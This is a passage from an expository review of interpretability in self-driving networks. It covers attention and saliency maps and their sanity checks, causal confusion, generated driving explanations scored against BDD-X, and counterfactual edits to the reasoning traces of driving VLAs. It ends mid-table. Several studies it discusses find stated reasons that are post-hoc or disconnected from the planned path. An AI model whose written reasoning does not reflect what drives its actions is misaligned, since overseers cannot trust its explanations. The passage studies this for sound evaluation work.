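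The remaining test uses fixed attention weights in a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the weights show which words matter, they should improve the network's performance. The scores below are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
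| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the deliberately different network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task, and the deliberately different ones did much worse on all but anaemia, so trained attention contains information about which words matter. This doesn't show that the weights determined a particular prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say their results should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful account. Much of the disagreement is over what an explanation has to be. Jain and Wallace ask for a faithful one, while Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as defensible if a plausible one is enough.

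A crash investigator needs a faithful explanation. The shuffling result is hard to dismiss for that purpose because it concerns the actual network and its prediction. If the output stays the same however the attention weights are shuffled, their placement did not determine it.

Neither pair of researchers studied driving, but Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test applies directly to Kim and Canny's network. That network keeps its 200 cells separate, so giving them equal weights scales them all equally, which is nearly the same as having no attention layer. The version that Kim and Canny trained without attention steered about as well on Comma.ai and Udacity. The network therefore didn't need selective attention on those roads, which is a reason to doubt that the bright regions were decisive. Attention did reduce the error on HCE, so there is more reason to think that the bright regions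 influenced the steering there.

### Maps made without attention

Many driving networks have no attention layer that produces a single map, so engineers compute one from the finished network. The simplest approach is to take the gradient of the steering command with respect to every pixel. Take a toy network with two inputs and the output

$$u = 3x_1 + 0.1x_2$$

If a model's output is $3x_1 + 0.1x_2$, the gradient is 3 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$, so a gradient map would highlight $x_1$. But when $x_1$ is 0 and $x_2$ is 50, the whole output of 5 comes from $x_2$. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0 and 5, their actual contributions. Integrated Gradients extends this idea to networks that are not simple sums by adding up gradients along a series of images from a blank one to the real one.

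Deconvolution runs a network's layers in reverse, from an active unit back to the pixels, to show which pattern activated that unit. Guided backpropagation combines this with gradients and discards negative values on the way back, which produces sharp images.

Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) at Nvidia designed *VisualBackProp* to be fast enough to run in a moving car. The method averages the activity in each convolutional layer into one picture. It then enlarges the deepest picture to the size of the one before it, multiplies the two together, and repeats with the result until it reaches the camera image. A spot ends up bright only if the network was active there at every level. The method takes less computing than the steering prediction, and it ran about ten times as fast as layer-wise relevance propagation, an established alternative, with similar-looking results.

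However, VisualBackProp uses only the convolutional layers, not the three later layers that turn their features into a steering command. Replacing the weights in those three layers with random numbers would make the car steer nonsensically but leave the map unchanged. The map can therefore show what the network detected, but not which of those features it used to steer.

The Nvidia group checked the maps against the steering in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*. On 200 images, they shifted the highlighted regions sideways and left the background in place, then did the reverse. Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background changed it much less. This test improves on causal filtering by measuring the change in the network's own output and by moving the regions instead of blacking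 them out. But the group first widened every highlighted region by 30 pixels, an amount they chose by trial, and moved all the regions together. The result therefore supports the map as a whole but doesn't show whether the lane line, the parked car or the strip of road around them affected the steering.

### Sanity checks for saliency maps

"Saliency map" is the general name for a picture that highlights the parts of an input that matter to a model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests that a method for making these maps should pass before anyone relies on it, and ran the tests on image classifiers.

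One test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the image. This destroys what the network learned, so its maps should change. The other test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network has learned no real connection between the images and their labels, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

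Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, a method that weights the last convolutional layer's activity by its gradients. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed as the network lost everything it had learned. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a simple program that involves no training, produces strikingly similar pictures. In a road scene, an edge detector would pick out lane markings, kerbs and the outlines of cars, which are what a person expects a good driving network to use.

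In the Integrated Gradients maps, a person could still make out the shape of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The positive and negative values in the maps changed almost at once, but a viewer who sees only bright and dark areas would miss that.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the weight test depends on the images used. Each picture in its experiments contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a network trained on the other object should produce a visibly different map. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed. A failure may therefore be due to the test images as well as the method. A pass is also limited evidence, because a map can change when the weights change and still highlight the wrong region.

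Even so, the warning about judging maps by eye applies to current work. *TuringPAI* (2026) uses Integrated Gradients maps from seven cameras to compare two image encoders for a driving VLA. One encoder's maps are more concentrated around important objects and weaker over sky, buildings and vegetation. The paper rightly presents this as a qualitative difference, since a map may look sensible because of the photograph rather than the model.

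*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026) replaces visual inspection of attention maps with a metric called Attention Mass, the average attention inside boxes drawn around traffic-critical objects. Its new planner scores higher than a baseline, which the paper presents as evidence that the planner bases its path on those objects. The metric makes comparisons less subjective, but it measures where attention falls, not whether the planned path would change if an object disappeared.

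### Tests on planners in 2026

*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recent removal test on camera-based planners. It covers BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, three networks that plan a path from six camera views. The method divides the views into small regions of similar colour and searches for a set of regions that matters to the plan. Keeping only that set should leave the planned path nearly unchanged, and removing it should change the path a great deal. Both changes are measured against the planner's original path, not against what a human driver did.

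Using both conditions also helps when regions are redundant. In the lane-line example, removing only the left line has no effect, but keeping only the left line preserves the path, so the line still counts as important.

Yang and colleagues compared their method with RISE, which uses random masks, and with EAGLE, a slower and more exhaustive search. The insertion score measures how quickly the original path returns as the top-ranked regions are restored, and higher is better. The deletion score measures how well that path is preserved as the same regions are removed, so lower is better.

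| Planner | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.652 | 0.424 | 320 |
| | EAGLE | 0.813 | 0.151 | 1,289 |
| | Yang and colleagues | 0.769 | 0.210 | 268 |
| UniAD | RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 |
| | EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 |
| | Yang and colleagues | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 |
| GenAD | RISE | 0.594 | 0.252 | 203 |
| | EAGLE | 0.836 | 0.082 | 658 |
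| | Yang and colleagues | 0.778 | 0.109 | 174 |

The two search methods have an advantage because they look for regions whose presence or absence changes the path, which is also what the scores measure. All the methods also fill hidden regions with a fixed value, so the worry about unnatural images remains. Still, the scores show that a few regions can account for much of a planned path. Finding them takes about three minutes per sample at best, which is fast enough for investigating a crash afterward but too slow for a display in a moving car.

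The maps were also somewhat useful for predicting bad plans. Yang and colleagues measured how concentrated each map was overall, within each camera view, and across the six cameras, on the theory that a planner relying on very little evidence is fragile. A simple formula using these three numbers ranked a plan that would hit something as riskier than one that would not about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 55% to 64% for formulas using the counts and positions of objects in the scene. If the theory is right, the sparse maps that Kim and Bansal wanted for readability are not always a good sign, because a planner that relies on one small region may fail if something covers it.

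Changing the attention weights has a real but small effect on the planned path. When Nagendra Prasad and colleagues boosted Alpamayo-R1's attention to the vehicle ahead in 50 lane-change scenes, the path moved in every case. Stronger boosts moved it further, by about 17 centimetres on average at the highest setting. But Alpamayo-R1 builds each path from random noise, and in a smaller check on three scenes, changing only the random seed moved the path by 3.23 metres on average, about 30 times as far as the boost did. The boosted paths also tended to drift towards the vehicle, so increasing attention to a hazard did not make the driving more cautious.

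### A faithful map of a bad reason

Even if a map passes every test, and hiding the bright region always changes what the car does, the network may still be driving for a bad reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes. One network learns from images that include the dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both imitate the recorded driver well, but the network that can see the lamp drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake when the lamp is on. The lamp stays off until the car brakes, so when a pedestrian steps out, the network doesn't brake.

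An accurate map of this network would highlight the lamp. Causal filtering would correctly keep that highlight, since hiding the lamp in the recorded video would stop the network from braking where the human braked. The lamp causes the network to brake, although it never caused the driver to. De Haan and colleagues call the network's mistake causal misidentification, but it is usually called causal confusion.

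They show that it arises in realistic driving too, using other researchers' results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Of two networks, the one that received the car's recent path as an extra input predicted recorded driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 compared with 0.989. But it drove worse, averaging 2.94 interventions compared with 1.30 and 6.49 collisions compared with 3.38, though the collision counts varied widely. A car's recent path is a strong clue to what its driver is about to do, much as the speedometer was in the Berkeley experiments, and a network can rely on it and make less use of what is visible on the road.

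More recorded driving does not necessarily help, because the lamp comes on with the brake in every recording. De Haan and colleagues instead train a single network that can work with any subset of its inputs. They then find the right subset by letting the network drive and scoring the results, or by asking an expert what to do in situations where the subsets disagree. With the lamp, an expert's answers would quickly identify the right subset, since the expert brakes for the pedestrian whether the lamp is on or off. Later researchers have found other fixes for particular cases, but *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that none has been shown to carry over to others, and calls the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning".

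A faithful map is still useful here, because a developer who sees the lamp highlighted knows to cover the dashboard. Most cases are less obvious. Kim and Canny treat attention to trees and bushes as a distraction for later layers to rule out, while the Nvidia group lists roadside bushes among the useful cues its network learned. Both could be right about their own networks. Bushes do mark the edge of many roads, and a network that follows them will steer well until it reaches a road where they grow elsewhere.

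## Can a car say in words why it braked?

An attention map can highlight a traffic light with a bright patch, but it cannot show that the car slowed down because the light was red. A passenger would also have to study the map during the ride. In 2018, Kim and colleagues therefore paired the controller with a second network that writes a short sentence about what the car is doing and why.

### A controller and a sentence generator

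The controller is a descendant of Kim and Canny's 2017 network. It takes in the latest four video frames and the car's current motion, and uses softmax to weight a grid of 12 by 20 cells. Unlike its predecessor, it predicts acceleration as well as change of course, so there is some braking to explain. Training minimises

$$\sum_t\bigl(e_t^2+d_t^2\bigr)+\lambda_c\sum_t H(\alpha^c_t)$$

where $e_t$ and $d_t$ are the controller's errors in acceleration and in change of course, measured against the human driver, and $H$ is the entropy of the controller's attention map $\alpha^c_t$. The 2017 penalty was meant to spread attention out. This one concentrates it, and a larger $\lambda_c$ gives fewer and smaller bright patches.

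The sentence generator is an LSTM that produces one word at a time. For every frame, it receives a weighted sum of the cells' features, together with the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course. Another set of weights, applied to the frames, lets each word draw on a different moment of the video. The output is a description ("the car slows down"), a separator, and an explanation ("because the light is red").

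Kim and colleagues trained the controller first and froze it while they trained the generator, so the generated sentence has no influence on the driving. The reasoning trace of a driving VLA, by contrast, might influence how the car drives.

What should tie the sentence to the controller is the attention map. Under *strong alignment*, the generator has no map of its own. It reuses the controller's weights and so receives the same weighted features. Under *weak alignment*, the generator computes its own map $\alpha^j$, and training adds a penalty for departing from the controller's:

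$$\mathcal{L}_a=\lambda_a\sum_t\sum_{i}\alpha^c_{t,i}\bigl(\log\alpha^c_{t,i}-\log\alpha^j_{t,i}\bigr)$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares departs from another, multiplied by a strength $\lambda_a$. It is zero when the two maps are identical. The formula multiplies each cell's difference by the controller's weight, so the penalty is large mainly when the generator gives too little weight to cells that the controller weighted heavily. Giving weight to a cell that had almost none in the controller's map adds little to the penalty, except by leaving less weight for the other cells.

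A four-cell example shows the asymmetry. If the controller puts 0.97 of its weight on a red light and 0.01 on each of three other cells, while the generator puts 0.25 on every cell, the divergence is 1.22. Swapping the two maps raises the divergence to 2.08, because the generator now puts only 0.03 of its weight on the three cells that hold 0.75 of the controller's.

For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained a rationalization model, which has its own attention map and no penalty for departing from the controller's. It still receives the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course, and it uses the same kind of image features. The experiment therefore tests the effect of matching the controller's map, not the effect of having access to the controller's outputs.

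Even if the two attention maps matched perfectly, that would only determine where the generator's attention is focused. Suppose both maps highlight a wet road. The generator can still produce "because the light is red" if people usually write that about cars slowing down in such places.

### BDD-X: reasons from onlookers

To train the generator, Kim and colleagues needed videos with reasons attached. They took 6,984 dashcam videos, totaling 77 hours, from a larger Berkeley collection. Most were about 40 seconds long and filmed in cities. The researchers then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and required them to know US driving rules and pass a qualification test.

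Each worker imagined being a driving instructor, marked when every action began and ended, and typed what the driver did and why in separate boxes. One worker wrote that a driver moved into the left lane because a school bus ahead was stopping. These annotations make up the BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation) dataset, which covers more than 26,000 actions.

The workers never spoke to the drivers. They could rewind and fast-forward the video, so they could attribute a slowdown to a turn that came later.

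Their reasons are also rather repetitive. The explanations contain some form of the word "light" 6,116 times and "red" 3,979 times, but "pedestrian" only 649 times. A generator can therefore match many of them by writing about traffic and lights.

### How much the sentences overlap

Kim and colleagues scored the generated sentences with BLEU-4, METEOR and CIDEr-D, which all measure how much wording a sentence shares with a human one. CIDEr-D is a variant of a measure that Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed for image captions. It breaks each sentence into all its runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words, and gives a run more weight the rarer it is in the dataset, so "pothole" counts for more than "the". For runs of $n$ words it then computes

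$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c,S)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

where $c$ is the generated sentence, $s_j$ is one of $m$ human reference sentences, and $g^n$ lists the weights of a sentence's runs. Each fraction is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they share nothing. The final score averages the four run lengths. CIDEr-D adds a penalty for differences in length and some protection against repeated phrases, and multiplies the result by ten. Kim and colleagues report it as a percentage, so a perfect match would score 1,000.

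Take the car that brakes for a wet road near a red light, and suppose the worker wrote "because the light is red". Leaving out the rarity weights and the factor of ten, some possible explanations would score as follows:

| Generated explanation | Similarity | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| because the light is red | 1.00 | False of the network |
| because the light is green | 0.68 | False of the network and of the scene |
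| because the road is wet | 0.21 | True of the network |
| as the signal turned red | 0.10 | Nearly the same meaning as the worker's |

The rarity weights would change these numbers, but the calculation would still use only the two sentences, not the video or the controller. Vedantam and colleagues say they are measuring "human-likeness". They also found that five reference sentences per image were too few to establish how most people would describe it, and collected 50. Most BDD-X actions have only one reference sentence.

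Kim and colleagues had two workers annotate the same 998 videos, which provides a baseline for comparing scores. Where the workers marked roughly the same stretch of video, their explanations scored 97.5 against each other, compared with 28.4 for explanations paired at random. In the 165 clips where both workers described the action in identical words, their explanations scored 200.7. When one of these explanations was replaced with one from a different video of the same action, the score was still 136.7. So someone who knew what the car did but nothing about the road it was on could get about two-thirds of the score.

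### Did alignment improve the explanations?

The table gives the main results. An explanation counted as correct if at least two of its three judges rated it correct.

| Model | $\lambda_c$ | CIDEr-D for explanations | Judged correct, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | 0 | 62.0 | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 0 | 62.2 | not judged |
| Strong alignment | 100 | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 0 | 64.2 | not judged |
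| Weak alignment | 100 | 69.5 | 66.0% |

On CIDEr-D, the best aligned model beat the rationalization model by 7.5 points, and every aligned model scored at least slightly higher. But the results include the rationalization model only with $\lambda_c=0$, where weak alignment was ahead by 2.2 points and strong alignment by 0.3. The rest of the gain came with more concentrated attention maps, and without a rationalization model trained on an equally concentrated controller, it is hard to say how much of it came from alignment. Kim and colleagues also give no spread over repeated training runs, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

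The judges' figures settle even less. For a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ clips, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.64\times0.36}{250}}\approx0.030$$

or 3 percentage points, and it is nearly the same for the other two models. The difference between two such figures has a standard error of about 4.3 points if they are independent. Weak alignment was ahead of rationalization by 2 points, or five clips out of 250, and ahead of strong alignment by 3.6 points. Both gaps are well within sampling error. With independent samples, it would take roughly 4,400 clips per model for a 2-point gap to pass the usual 95% threshold. All three models explained the same 250 clips, so a clip-by-clip comparison could be more sensitive, but the paper reports only the totals.

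The human judges found no clear difference, so I think their evaluation supports the automatic scores less strongly than Kim and colleagues say. Strong alignment, the design with the tightest link to the controller, even came last. Kim and colleagues suggest that its map may include places that matter because something, such as a stop sign, *could* be there, and that these confuse the generator.

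Concentrating the maps also made the controller less accurate. The mean error in acceleration was 2.29 metres per second squared with no entropy penalty, 2.33 with $\lambda_c=10$, 2.68 with 100, and 5.02 with 1,000, which is about half the acceleration of a falling object. The error in course rose proportionally less, from 6.06 to 6.94 degrees.

The setting of 10 looks like a good trade-off. It raised the acceleration error by under 2%, and the CIDEr-D score under weak alignment rose from 64.2 to 68.6. Increasing the setting to 100 added only one more point and brought the total rise in error to 17%. At either setting, the penalty produces a different controller, so the better sentences accompany a network that imitates the driver slightly less well. Causal filtering could also thin out the maps, and it leaves the controller unchanged, but Kim and colleagues left it for future work. Their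 generator was therefore aligned to unfiltered maps, which may highlight regions that had no effect on the driving.

### Agreement with people is not truth about the controller

The more serious weakness is that the reference sentences come from onlookers, so a high score shows that the generator writes what an onlooker would write. If a controller brakes for a bad reason, a generator scores lower for reporting that reason than for giving a respectable one. A developer looking for faults needs the generator to report the bad reason.

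One of the paper's examples comes close to this. A car slows down while the controller's attention is on the vehicle ahead. The weakly aligned model's explanation is that "the car in front is moving slowly", while the rationalization model's is that the car is turning right. Kim and colleagues present this as a success for alignment because the rationalization model missed the vehicle. But the worker who annotated the clip had written "in preparation of a turn", which matches the rationalization model's explanation better.

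The sentences can also fail to match what the controller does, because a person was driving in every BDD-X video. The controller only predicted what that person would do, often with large errors. When the driver braked and the controller would have carried on, the reference sentence still explains the braking, so the generator learns to give reasons for something its controller did not do.

Kim and colleagues concede that their training sentences "are post-hoc rationalizations", but argue that the visible evidence often makes the cause clear anyway. For example, a right-turn sign explains a right turn, even if nobody asked the driver. They also point out that tying the generator to the controller's map brought its sentences closer to human ones, improving "their plausibility from a human perspective, which is a good sign".

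The argument about visible evidence is fair, but it concerns the human driver. A turn sign may explain why the person turned and have no effect on the network. The improved scores are some evidence that the controller's attention map picks out objects people would mention. If the map had been bright only over irrelevant things, forcing the generator to match it should have made the sentences less like human ones. The scores don't show that a particular sentence names what caused a particular prediction. Kim and colleagues did not change a scene, say by turning a red light green, to see whether the braking and the sentence changed together.

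Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) later described the same problem in general terms in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They conclude that when a text generator learns from human explanations, plausibility dominates and faithfulness is not guaranteed. They advise against testing faithfulness with human judges or human reference answers, because people who could tell whether an explanation was true of a model would not need the explanation. By that standard, neither the CIDEr-D scores nor the 250 judged clips show whether the sentences are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is pointless to demand perfect faithfulness, and ask for measures of degree instead. The survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied the criticism to driving and named "low assurance of faithfulness" as a major limitation of the work so far.

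### ADAPT, DriveGPT4 and the scoring since

*ADAPT* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) still used BDD-X but replaced the older networks with transformers. One shared network turns 32 video frames into features. From these, one branch writes the description and the explanation, and another predicts speed and course. Training both branches together raised the explanations' CIDEr score to 102.6, from 89.7 without the control branch. Learning to predict the driving evidently helps a model write human-sounding reasons for it. However, neither branch receives the other's output, and either can run alone, so the explanation and the control prediction can disagree without the system detecting it.

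ADAPT scored 102.6, above the 97.5 that two annotators got when compared with each other. The comparison is rough because the clips differ, but a system that agrees with annotators about as well as they agree with each other has little to gain from a higher score.

Human judges accepted 90.3% of ADAPT's reasons. Jin and colleagues list this beside 66.0% for the 2018 model, but the two tests were different. ADAPT's judges saw the correct description of the action next to the generated reason, while the judges in 2018 saw the reason with the action left blank. When ADAPT's judges saw its own description and reason together, they accepted 82.7%.

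In *DriveGPT4*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) turned BDD-X into questions and answers for a large language model, Llama 2, which also writes the predicted speed and turning angle as text. They added 40,000 exchanges written by ChatGPT, which worked from the BDD-X sentences, the recorded control signals and a list of detected objects, but not the video. Many of the new explanations therefore elaborate on an onlooker's guess about why the car acted as it did. Xu and colleagues also removed clips whose text did not fit the control signals. This is sensible cleaning, but it means the stated reason and the driving already match in the clips that remain.

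DriveGPT4 scored 98.7 on CIDEr for its explanations, and ADAPT scored 80.0 on the same clips, well below the figure in the ADAPT paper. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when both use BDD-X. For description and explanation together, DriveGPT4 scored 113.2 on easy scenes, such as driving straight or standing still, and 57.3 on hard ones, such as turns and changing lights. Xu and colleagues considered word-overlap scores "already sufficient" for the BDD-X questions. They used ChatGPT as a grader only for the more open-ended questions that ChatGPT had written, and averaged three runs because its grades varied between runs.

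Scoring later changed, mostly to catch differences in meaning. In *LingoQA*, Marcu, Chen and colleagues (2023) at the self-driving company Wayve criticised both systems for relying on word overlap. They trained a small text classifier, Lingo-Judge, to decide whether an answer is correct given a human's answer. Across 17 models, its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings, compared with 0.85 for CIDEr. In the example above, it would probably reject "because the light is green" and accept "as the signal turned red". But it would also reject "because the road is wet", since it receives only the question and the two answers.

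More recent benchmarks use large language models as graders. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) used two of them to rate the reasoning of 13 models from 0 to 2. One driving model, Orion, answered an above-average 57% of the questions correctly but had the lowest reasoning score, 0.19. Such grading can detect correct answers that have almost no reasoning behind them, which word overlap could not do reliably. However, it cannot show whether good reasoning influenced the driving.

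*WorldVLM* (2026) still measures word overlap, using BLEU and the related ROUGE to assess the quality of its model's reasoning. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) calls BDD-X a clean benchmark for "causal explanation quality", a much stronger claim than Kim and colleagues made for it.

One new dataset, *NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), deals with the onlooker problem by having drivers explain their own actions. The 35 experienced drivers and instructors drove through Brisbane and gave their explanations either at the wheel or afterwards while watching a replay. With 2,050 events, the dataset is much smaller than BDD-X. The explanations often mention what the driver expected to happen next, such as a car behind that might not stop in time, which an onlooker can only guess at. The reference sentences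 are therefore closer to the driver's actual reasons, but a network trained to imitate that driver may still brake for some other reason. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, calls for changing the stated reasoning to see whether the action changes with it, a test that none of these scores includes.

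## Does the written reasoning of current driving models determine what the car does?

A driving VLA writes its reasoning trace before it plans a path, so a researcher can pause it after the trace, edit the text and let it continue. For example, if the researcher changes "pass the stopped truck on the left" to "pass the stopped truck on the right", a model that acts on its reasoning should shift its path. Three groups have published such tests since October 2025. In most of the models they tested, the path depended very little on the meaning of the text. In Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, the meaning did affect the path, but much less than the camera images did.

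### How the text reaches the path

A language model produces words, but a car needs positions in metres. According to *Reasoning-VLA* (2025), most designs produce these positions in one of two ways. Either the model writes the path as special action tokens, one at a time, as it would write words, or a separate module converts the model's internal state into numbers.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoVLA as a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, with an added codebook of action tokens. AutoVLA generates several steps of reasoning and then the action tokens, each of which can depend on every word before it. The reasoning can therefore influence the car's path very directly.

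ORION has a much narrower route. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ORION*, use a language model that answers a series of questions about the scene, the recent past and the right action. Its last output is a single planning token $s$, drawn from

$$s\sim p(s\mid x_s,x_h,x_q,x_a)$$

where $x_s$ stands for the current scene, $x_h$ for the history, $x_q$ for the user's instruction and $x_a$ for the answers the model has just written. A separate planner turns the token's vector into a path and never receives the answers themselves. The words can therefore affect the path only by changing that one vector.

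In the Alpamayo models, a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason writes one sentence that gives a decision and its cause. A smaller transformer, the action expert, then produces the path. It has access to the data that Cosmos-Reason has stored for the images, the car's recent motion and the sentence. As *Alpamayo-R1* describes, the action expert begins with random numbers in place of 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, and improves them in ten steps:

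$$\mathbf{a}_{t+0.1}=\mathbf{a}_t+0.1\,\mathbf{v}(\mathbf{a}_t,o,\text{Reason})$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the current set of pairs, $o$ the images and recent motion, and $\mathbf{v}$ the correction that the expert computes. A simple model of vehicle motion converts the result into positions. Alpamayo-1.5 has the same architecture. According to Manalu and colleagues, the Alpamayo-R1 they tested learned only by imitation, while Alpamayo-1.5 also went through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many outputs and a program rewards the better ones.

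None of these designs forces the path to depend on the written reasoning, because information about the scene and the car's motion can also reach the path without passing through the text. The model writes the text from that same information, so the text adds nothing new about the road. In the training examples, the text, the scene and the driver's path normally agree, so a network trained only to imitate drivers can reduce its error equally well by using the text or bypassing it.

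### Training with and without reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether reasoning improves planning by training models without it. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 samples, from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded real driving. Each sample has camera images, a written piece of reasoning, the human driver's path over the next three seconds, and text giving the car's velocity, its motion over the past three seconds and the next point on its route. GPT-4.1 wrote the driving decision in each piece of reasoning after being given the driver's path, so it was explaining a known action, as the onlookers who annotated BDD-X were. It was instructed not to reveal that it had been given the path.

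Song and colleagues then trained copies of the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-VL on versions of the data with different parts missing. They tested each copy on 200 scenes of each of 14 types. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the driver's, and the closed-loop score measures how well the model drives in a simulator where other road users do not react to it. Both scores are out of 100, and the table gives the results for three-second plans.

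| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, state text and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Images and state text | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| State text only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Images, reasoning and state text without past motion | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| Images and reasoning | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

Leaving out the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the images, made almost no difference. Leaving out the state text lowered the score by 38 points in the open-loop test and 13 in the closed-loop test. Song and colleagues therefore propose the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis, which holds that the reasoning such training produces is "an ancillary byproduct rather than a causal mediator" of the plan.

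The blind model's success also casts doubt on the test, which can hardly show whether reasoning about the road helps if a model can pass without seeing the road. In scenes where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, the blind model had an open-loop score of 90.81, slightly above the 90.14 of the model with images and reasoning. It had no information about the pedestrian, but the state text included the car's low speed, the same shortcut as the speedometer in the Berkeley experiments. Song and colleagues acknowledge that such scores reflect a weakness of current benchmarks.

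A fairer test would compare a model that reasons with one that does not, both without the state text. The study's closest comparison is with OmniDrive, a driving model that learned the same material as separate questions and writes no reasoning before its path. Without state text, OmniDrive scored 57.32 and 79.69, slightly better than the reasoning model. This agrees with the hypothesis, but the two models also differ in architecture.

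In a later version of their paper, Song and colleagues edited the model's reasoning directly, a test that Manalu and colleagues describe the study as lacking. They replaced the driving decision in the reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model plan. The open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39, and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17.

These scores are too coarse to show that the path did not change. In the open-loop test, a three-second plan counts as a miss only if some point is more than 6 metres from the driver's path, and the model loses points for average error only when it exceeds 8 metres. A path could therefore shift by a metre or two without affecting the score. The closed-loop score would fall if a shift caused a crash or took the car off the road, so the false decisions evidently seldom did either.

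Stronger evidence comes from changing the state text. Song and colleagues used a version of the reasoning model that was also trained with reinforcement learning, and added a false sideways velocity equal to a tenth of the car's speed. Across 300 scenes, the end of the planned path moved by 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as that velocity would have carried the car. They also mirrored the car's past motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the plan switched sides while the written reasoning still supported the original direction.

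They also measured how the model distributed its attention while it was writing the path:

| Layer | State text | Reasoning | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 11.5% | 17.1% | 2.5% |
| Middle | 17.9% | 21.1% | 2.5% |
| Final | 27.0% | 19.4% | 1.8% |

Most of the remaining attention went to other text. The attention figures do not support a claim as strong as Song and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning and planning are "almost entirely disconnected". The reasoning received more attention than the state text in two of the three layers and far more than the images in all of them. These totals favour long passages, and the reasoning is much longer than the state text, so the state text probably received more attention per word. The mirrored-motion test is much stronger evidence of a disconnect.

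### Editing the model's own reasoning

Manalu and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, worked with four finished models and did no training of their own. They measured how far the path moved, which avoids the problem with coarse scores. Their method works as follows for one sentence:

1. The model writes "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" and plans a path.
2. A language model reverses the sentence to "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". The driving model plans again from the same images and the same random seed.
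3. The language model also rewords the original without changing its meaning, for example to "Move slightly left because a stopped truck is in the way on the right". The driving model plans a third time.
4. The researchers measure how far the second and third paths are from the first, and subtract one distance from the other.

The distance is the average displacement error, used here to compare two paths from the same model. In symbols,

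$$\Delta_T=d_T-d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

where $d_T$ is the distance caused by edit $T$. Suppose the reversed sentence moves the path by 0.90 metres and the harmless rewording by 0.26 metres. The difference, 0.64 metres, is the part due to the change in meaning. Blanking all the cameras moves Alpamayo-1.5's path by 3.28 metres on average, so the change in meaning has 0.64 / 3.28, or about 20%, of the effect of blanking the cameras.

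Using the same random seed is essential for the Alpamayo models, because in the attention-boosting experiment, changing only the seed moved Alpamayo-R1's path about as far as blanking the cameras does here.

Besides reversing decisions, Manalu and colleagues negated them with a fixed template or swapped in a decision from another scene. As controls, they deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, a set of driving scenes with questions and answers, and 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, Nvidia's driving dataset. The table shows how far the path moved on average, in metres, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase. The last column shows the full effect of blanking the cameras.

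| Model and dataset | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision swapped | Text deleted | Filler text | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.196 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.450 | 0.393 | 2.37 |
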